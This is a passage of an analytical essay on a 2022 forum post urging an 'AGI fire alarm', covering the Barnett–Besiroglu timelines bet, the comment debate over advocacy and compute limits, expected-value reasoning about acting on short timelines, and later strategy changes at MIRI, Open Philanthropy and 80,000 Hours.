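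The 2027 and 2050 forecasts differ mostly because they use different definitions, and exploring 24 rooms of a video game is much easier than outdoing a good lawyer, accountant and engineer. But forecasters have also underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. This is a good reason to think 2050 is too late, although success in mathematics is weaker evidence about occupations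 where answers are harder to check.

### The bet

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both worked on forecasting AI, had replied to the post on 9 April, while the community prediction was still falling. They thought its claim "strongly overstated" and feared that EA leadership would do something hasty. So Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to stake up to $1,000 that no more than one of these seven things would happen by a given date:

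- An AI scores above 80% in every MMLU subject.
- An AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- An AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS at the first attempt.
- An AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).
- A lab trains a single model using more than 10³⁰ calculations, or hardware time worth $1 billion.
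- A robot washes dishes, unloads them from a dishwasher and stacks them in a cabinet, reliably and at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds for 1 January 2026, or 3:1 in their own favour for 1 January 2030. Someone who takes the even bet should believe that the probability of at least two milestones being met by the deadline is above 50%. In the 2030 version, the taker risks three dollars to win one, so the bet breaks even when the probability p of two or more milestones satisfies p × 1 = (1 − p) × 3, which gives p = 75%. A commenter mistakenly wrote that the pair had bet against the milestones being more than 25% likely by 2030, but 25% is the chance of winning that Barnett and Besiroglu needed to break even.

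This matters because the post had claimed only "more than 30%". A reader might have agreed with that figure and been certain that at least two milestones would be met if the post was right. To reach 75% overall, they would also have needed to give at least two milestones a 64% chance of being met if the post was wrong (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.64 ≈ 0.75). A reader could therefore consistently believe the post and turn down the bet, as one commenter said of their own position.

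Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so the post's author should give them a probability of far more than 30%. He also thought the even-odds bet for 2026 challenged the author's remark that the big changes would be obvious within three years. The author now said they regretted that remark. Barnett's answer is fair for the 2026 bet, but "far more than 30%" is not the same as 75%.

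Barnett and the post's author also disagreed about what the milestones measured. Barnett said he would be baffled if AGI could be imminent while AI was still bad at driving, washing dishes and solving maths word problems. The post's author thought a system could be dangerous if it was extremely capable at software engineering, even if it understood the physical world poorly. Of the seven milestones, the author considered only MMLU and APPS likely to be met in the future they had imagined. Those two would have been just enough to win, and the author said they would probably take the 2026 bet.

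In the end the pair confirmed bets with two other people. Tomás B. took the 2026 version at $500 each, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 version, putting up $1,500 against $500. A commenter later wondered whether so few people took the bet, on a forum full of people with short timelines, because they didn't actually believe those timelines. That may have been a reason, but the terms were poor for anyone who expected catastrophe, since they would collect their winnings just when money had stopped mattering. Even if the world carried on as normal, the 2030 taker stood to earn 33% over nearly eight years, or under 4% a year. The pair did offer a series of two-year contracts instead.

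Barnett said from the start that he expected to lose the 2030 bet, but took it because the odds were good. With a 40% chance of winning, for example, the pair would gain $300 on average (0.4 × $1,500 − 0.6 × $500).

### Conceding early

In June 2022 Google's Minerva model scored just over 50% on MATH, up from a previous best of 6.9%. Barnett cut his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, the break-even points. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. It wasn't clear on either date that any milestone had been met. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but Barnett doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. He expected to lose eventually and thought any win would be on a technicality.

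In his retrospective, he criticised almost every item in the list. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and the trend pointed to 90% within a few years. Training compute was doubling every six months, fast enough to pass the threshold in time. He had assumed MATH was difficult because its creators said so. When he downloaded it, he estimated that about 80% of the problems needed only routine methods, and he learned that the old record of 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a small model even then. Programs could pass the tests in APPS without being correct. Most human drivers cover far more than 100,000 miles in a lifetime, so that threshold was lower than it sounded. The only prediction he still stood by was the one about dishes, a task very similar to the one a panellist had offered Yudkowsky in 2017.

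At least two milestones have since been met, both before the 2026 deadline. In May 2024 Google reported that a specialised version of its Gemini model scored 91.1% on MATH without tools, choosing among 256 attempts at each problem. Commenters disagreed about whether some MATH problems had been in models' training data, which the bet's rules forbade. The IMO milestone is less doubtful because the contest uses new problems each year. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The remaining five milestones are harder to judge because they depend on figures that companies rarely publish, such as the cost of one training run or the number of mistakes that Tesla drivers prevented. In February 2025 a Manifold market, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*,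 gave the pair an 8% chance.

A commenter argued that Barnett should accept the short-timelines claim because he had lost a test of it. Barnett disagreed because he thought very impressive software could exist for a long time before it transformed human life, with regulation or war causing delays. That defence is reasonable, but he could have made it whichever milestones had been reached. He did admit on Manifold that his timelines had been too long. In *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, he wrote that ChatGPT had persuaded him that language models could learn to reason over many steps more easily than he had thought. His median for AI that would radically transform human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047.

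He defined that transformation as the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or something equally significant. He thought the most likely date was around 2035, but his median was 2047 because he allowed for three to ten years of delay from regulation, for unrelated catastrophes, and for a 15% chance that he and others were fundamentally wrong about AI. Without such setbacks, he would have bet weakly on a date before 2039. He also thought AI could be general and dangerous well before it could make the economy grow that fast. His median therefore doesn't contradict the post, which forecast danger and made no prediction about growth.

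## Whether to act as if AGI were near

Readers who accepted the author's odds still had to decide whether to follow the post's proposal. The author wanted EA as a whole to campaign among AI researchers for limits on computing power, starting with those who would be revising their views because of the April papers. The author reasoned that even developers who trusted themselves wouldn't want anyone else to release an AI agent onto the internet without a reliable off-switch.

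An early version of the post called for "mass public advocacy". A commenter objected that public opinion changes slowly and that a public campaign might make it harder for experts to decide well. The author explained that they meant advocacy among researchers, including those outside the leading labs, and changed the wording. The limits on computing power also stayed vague. In the comments, the author suggested monitoring the supply of chips so that nobody could assemble a huge data centre, and giving such work the same stigma as experiments on humans. They thought this would easily gain a decade, but did not estimate how long it would take to set up.

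Karnofsky's link to Anthropic made him an awkward choice to start the campaign. He had said in an interview that he was excited about the company, but that he and his wife owned equity in it, which gave him about as large a conflict of interest as he could have. Limits on computing power would have affected Anthropic directly, so people could have questioned his motives whether or not he raised the alarm.

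### The objections and the author's replies

The commenter who spent time around EA leadership feared that EA would use up its credibility, achieve nothing, and get caught up in a complicated scheme that left no room for careful thought. They offered to argue for any strategy that could be shown to work. The author replied by private message and later publicly cited the comment as one of their reasons for withdrawing the call.

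Someone else thought the alarm could do the most harm if it succeeded. Governments would rush out poorly aimed bans to look as though they were doing everything possible, and would hand control to agencies that EA couldn't influence. The author agreed that this was a real risk and urged anyone planning independent efforts to coordinate centrally first. This was a big concession, because raising an alarm on a public forum encourages people to act before anybody can coordinate them.

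The alarm might also have made AGI more attractive. One commenter worried that people would believe AI could transform civilisation within ten years, but not that it was very hard to make safe. The author answered that the sharpest people in AI already knew it could be transformative that soon and everyone else would learn this within a few years, so there was little to lose by publicising how hard it was to make safe.

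Several commenters thought that short timelines favoured working directly with the labs. One cited Karnofsky's view that, if takeoff is fast and few groups are involved, people should concentrate on "very direct" work such as solving alignment and improving the culture of the leading labs. This commenter suggested sending free safety consultants to DeepMind and OpenAI. A safety researcher replied that both labs already had safety teams and lacked talent more than money. The author's main argument against relying on a few labs was that none of them had a secret ingredient, so many teams would eventually build AGI. Another reply, apparently also by the author, asked who one would even call at BAAI, a research institute in Beijing. The argument about many teams is reasonable if the labs have made similar progress, but it concerns what happens over many years, so it fits badly with an emergency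 that might be over in three years.

The longest dispute was about rival states. A critic doubted that the United States and China, which saw each other as competitors, would both give up a technology that might bring an unlimited advantage. The critic argued that nuclear arms control had needed years of work and physical inspections, and that AI had no equivalent. The author replied that cheating brings no reward if AGI kills whoever builds it, so governments would cheat only if they misunderstood the danger. Another commenter pointed out that the reward comes earlier, from powerful systems just short of AGI. The author accepted that nobody would give those up, and hoped that governments would stop at systems that don't pursue a goal without limit.

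That hope depends on everyone knowing where the line is and believing that others will stay behind it. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and a commenter counted at least four of them as failures of nonproliferation. The author noted that eight of the nine had never used theirs. But a country can keep nuclear weapons for decades without using them, whereas the author argued that just running an unsafe AGI could cause the disaster.

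The post also dismissed the danger of crying wolf, arguing that AI's effects on society would be obvious within three years even without a catastrophe. A critic replied that "crying wolf is always a thing" and that large effects on society are very different from a 30% chance of extreme danger. The critic also objected that the author had named no event that could show the forecast to be wrong. The author kept their probabilities but agreed that the post was too vague about what would happen and about the harm an alarm could do.

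Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, returned to this problem in 2023, after prominent AI scientists and company heads had publicly warned of extinction. He thought AGI was probably more than ten years away, and feared that by 2028 the warnings might look silly, just as the most dangerous period was beginning and support mattered most. He proposed continuing to warn people while stressing that nobody knew the date, and working with researchers who study AI's present harms, since they might be the ones who looked right in five years. One reader replied that few people would think the warnings foolish because AI would still be improving impressively, which Ó hÉigeartaigh called a strong counter-argument. 2028 has not yet arrived, but AI has not stalled in a way that would make the warnings look foolish.

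### What the author withdrew

The post's author retracted the statement that "we should pull the fire-alarm" but kept the probabilities for roughly human-level AGI, and still thought that the recent news had shortened timelines across the field. So the word "RETRACTED" in the title can mislead people who read no further.

The author gave two reasons. An alarm was unlikely to produce the deliberate, concerted effort that coordination would require. It was also unclear that AGI built in the way they had described would rapidly improve itself, which they called the main concern behind such an alarm. They added that the post was rash, lacked clear goals, and was really an attempt to express exasperation. The first reason would apply even if AGI were certain to arrive in five years. The second reduces the urgency only if a slower takeoff would leave people time to respond.

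The economist Alex Tabarrok, writing on Marginal Revolution, asked when anyone would know to "pull the plug" on AI, and whether that would be too late. He compared AI to a pandemic, which is easiest to stop early, when car accidents are still killing more people than the disease and a lockdown seems absurd. The comparison shows why waiting for visible harm is dangerous. But health officials can count cases and have some idea of what a lockdown does, and the fire-alarm post had no equally reliable measure or remedy.

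### Dignity and outs

Yudkowsky had already taken a much gloomier view in "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", posted on 1 April 2022. He argued that humanity would almost certainly fail to make AGI safe, and that people who wanted to keep trying needed a goal they could achieve. He proposed that they help humanity die with more "dignity", which he measured by the logarithm of its odds of survival.

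If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. Raising p from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one bit. So does raising it from 33% to 50%, although that increase in probability is about 167 times as large. Using the logarithm affects motivation, since a tiny improvement no longer looks negligible, but it doesn't change which plan is best, because log odds go up whenever the probability does.

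Much of Yudkowsky's post warns against desperate plans. Some people reason that everyone is doomed unless their scheme works, so they may as well assume that it will. Yudkowsky thought that people who do this once soon do it again. After two such assumptions, each independent and 10% likely, they are planning for a world with a 1% chance of being real. He preferred to face the likely outcome and be ready in case some of his pessimism was mistaken. He also told readers not to run through the streets wailing, because others would associate the belief with people who can't control their emotions. But he rejected hiding the danger to keep everyone calm. By that standard, it was right to publish the forecast in the fire alarm post, but harder to justify attaching an alarm to it.

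The post's April Fools' Day date confused people, as did its final answer, which assures a worried reader that it was all a joke. A MIRI colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and that answer were jokes. MIRI had not given up, and did not require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's outlook. The five who answered a survey the year before gave chances of failure ranging from 66% to 98%.

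Within days Jeffrey Ladish replied with *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a losing player's "outs" are the draws that could still win the game, and a good player plans for one even if it is unlikely. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's under a less depressing name. "Dying with dignity" made him think of terminally ill patients accepting death, and a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant pessimism was hurting their motivation.

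Commenters objected that card players know their outs and people facing AGI do not. Someone who can think of only one way to survive may take terrible risks for it and ruin better chances they haven't noticed. Another commenter doubted that the idea would work for a large group, because a hundred people each playing to their own outs would often get in one another's way. Ladish agreed that finding outs was most of the work, and said that long odds didn't excuse bad plans. The first objection also applies to the fire alarm post, which treated advocacy and limits on computing power as outs before anyone had shown that they were.

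### When a 10% or 30% chance should change a plan

The author thought their proposals made sense even for someone who put the chance of a three-to-seven-year timeline at only 30%. The commenter who put it at about 10% wanted AI researchers to change what they were doing, but thought EA organisations should keep most of their attention on longer timescales. Choosing between these positions requires some estimate of what each plan would achieve, as well as a probability.

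Suppose an organisation that trains safety researchers is considering a switch to an advocacy campaign. These invented scores represent how much useful work each plan would produce.

| Plan | AGI within seven years | AGI later |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy campaign | 6 | 2 |
| Training researchers | 1 | 4 |

Switching gains 5 points if AGI comes soon and loses 2 if it doesn't. If p is the chance that it comes soon, switching is worthwhile when 5p > 2(1 − p), or when p is above 2/7 (about 29%). At 30%, the expected gain is only 0.1 points (0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 2). At 10%, the expected loss is 1.3 points. In general, the break-even chance is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, so it depends heavily on the values assumed for each.

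| Assumption | Gain if AGI comes soon | Loss if it comes later | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as above | 5 | 2 | 29% |
| A false alarm also costs 1 point of credibility | 5 | 3 | 38% |
| Same credibility cost, but with no workable plan the campaign scores 2 instead of 6 if AGI comes soon | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Same credibility cost, but work counts triple if AGI comes soon | 15 | 3 | 17% |
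| Same as the row above, and work counts a third as much if AGI comes later | 15 | 1 | 6% |

Even a modest loss of credibility from a false alarm is enough to make a 30% chance of near-term AGI too low to justify acting as if it were near. The argument over crying wolf therefore mattered, but having no plan matters even more.

Anna Salamon (2022), a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, made a similar point about people's lives in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*. She argued that skipping sleep may help with a problem that must be solved in five hours, but not with one that will last a year. Even the shortest timeline in the fire alarm post, three years, is too long for skipping sleep to help. She also argued that people who don't know how to solve a problem should be slow to give up general abilities that might help, even when the deadline is close. Salamon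 would not have been surprised if the most dangerous period was two years away or more than thirty, and said her advice depended more on how little people knew about making AI safe than on any date. She saw people in EA losing their hobbies and intellectual interests, and burning out on things like machine learning internships with no clear benefit.

The multipliers in the last two rows come from *Timelines to what?* (June 2026). Compared with scenarios from 2029 to 2036, it treats work as three times as effective in earlier scenarios and a third as effective in later ones. The essay adapts these figures from a 2024 staff survey at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and warns that they may be completely wrong. With both multipliers, even a 10% chance of early AGI would justify the switch.

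People disagree about whether such multipliers are reasonable. A commenter on Toby Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026) argued that most people should focus on short timelines, partly because fewer people are working on the problem now and partly because it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) responds that this kind of argument leaves out major advantages of working on longer timelines. The research note is tentative, but it is right to separate how likely a scenario is from how much anyone can do in it. Slow projects can also be worthwhile despite a fair risk of finishing too late, since a book with a one-in-five chance of appearing too late keeps 80% of its expected value.

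A movement can also divide its people between plans, an option missing from the post's call for a collective switch. One commenter half-seriously suggested a trade in which everyone would work on short-timelines projects for three years and, if the world survived, on long-timelines projects for the next fifteen. The commenter doubted that people would give up so much, and nothing would have forced those who expected short timelines to keep their side of the trade once the three years were over.

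### What organisations did later

Karnofsky never sounded the alarm in the form the author wanted, but he changed his own work. In 2023 he took leave from running Open Philanthropy to explore working on AI safety, because he was very concerned that transformative AI might arrive soon, possibly within the decade, though he did not think this was more than 50% likely. He hoped to help develop safety standards that the major labs would accept, which is closer to what the post's critics had recommended than to mass advocacy. Open Philanthropy later made him its Director of AI Strategy, a role devoted only to AI. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, he now works at Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models.

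MIRI moved in the direction the post had urged, but gave other reasons. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it had put policy and public communication ahead of research during 2023. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The public and policymakers had also taken warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. A poll of most of its researchers that autumn gave a median forecast of nine years until AGI. MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. Failing that, it wanted governments to build the legal and technical means to stop AI development if they later decided to. This second aim partly answers Tabarrok, because governments can prepare to stop before they agree on when to do it.

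Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, dissented in a footnote to the update. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and expected more from persuading lab leaders and building a scientific consensus than from regulation in the next one to three years. Her view was closer than MIRI's new policy to the post's idea of advocacy among experts.

In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours announced that it planned to put almost all its new effort into AI, which it had ranked as the most pressing problem since 2016. It cited the speed of recent progress, the rapid growth in resources going into AI, and a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms were fixed. It acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" and that other causes would get less attention. The charity originally described AGI as plausible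 by 2030. In early 2026 it changed this to "within the next decade", and it now considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It kept the strategy, which is consistent if the chance of near-term AGI needed to justify it is low enough.

MIRI has continued to campaign. In November 2025 it published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed halting dangerous advances while leaving people free to use current, safe AI. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a MIRI news and analysis channel and reported six new papers by its governance team. MIRI's blog now includes a memo for policymakers that collects statements of China's willingness to engage on AI governance. The memo partly answers the old objection about rival states, though being willing to talk is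 far from keeping an agreement. The blog also reports that AI company heads and over a thousand employees have called for a possible slowdown of the industry, which is much closer to the expert support the post sought than anything in 2022.

None of these organisations cites the post as a reason for its decisions, and the reasons they give mostly concern later events. Three years after the post, a LessWrong commenter nevertheless concluded that it had been right and its critics wrong, and that EA would plausibly have done better to start campaigning at the time. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, more than seven months after the retraction, not one month after it as the commenter wrote. MIRI thought ChatGPT had helped to make people willing to discuss extinction, so a campaign in April would have faced a less receptive audience for longer than the commenter supposed. But MIRI was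 also surprised by how reasonably people responded, which suggests that campaigners had been too pessimistic about the public before anyone tried. Another commenter, writing a year after the post, thought that the alarm had been justified but that the plan would not have helped.
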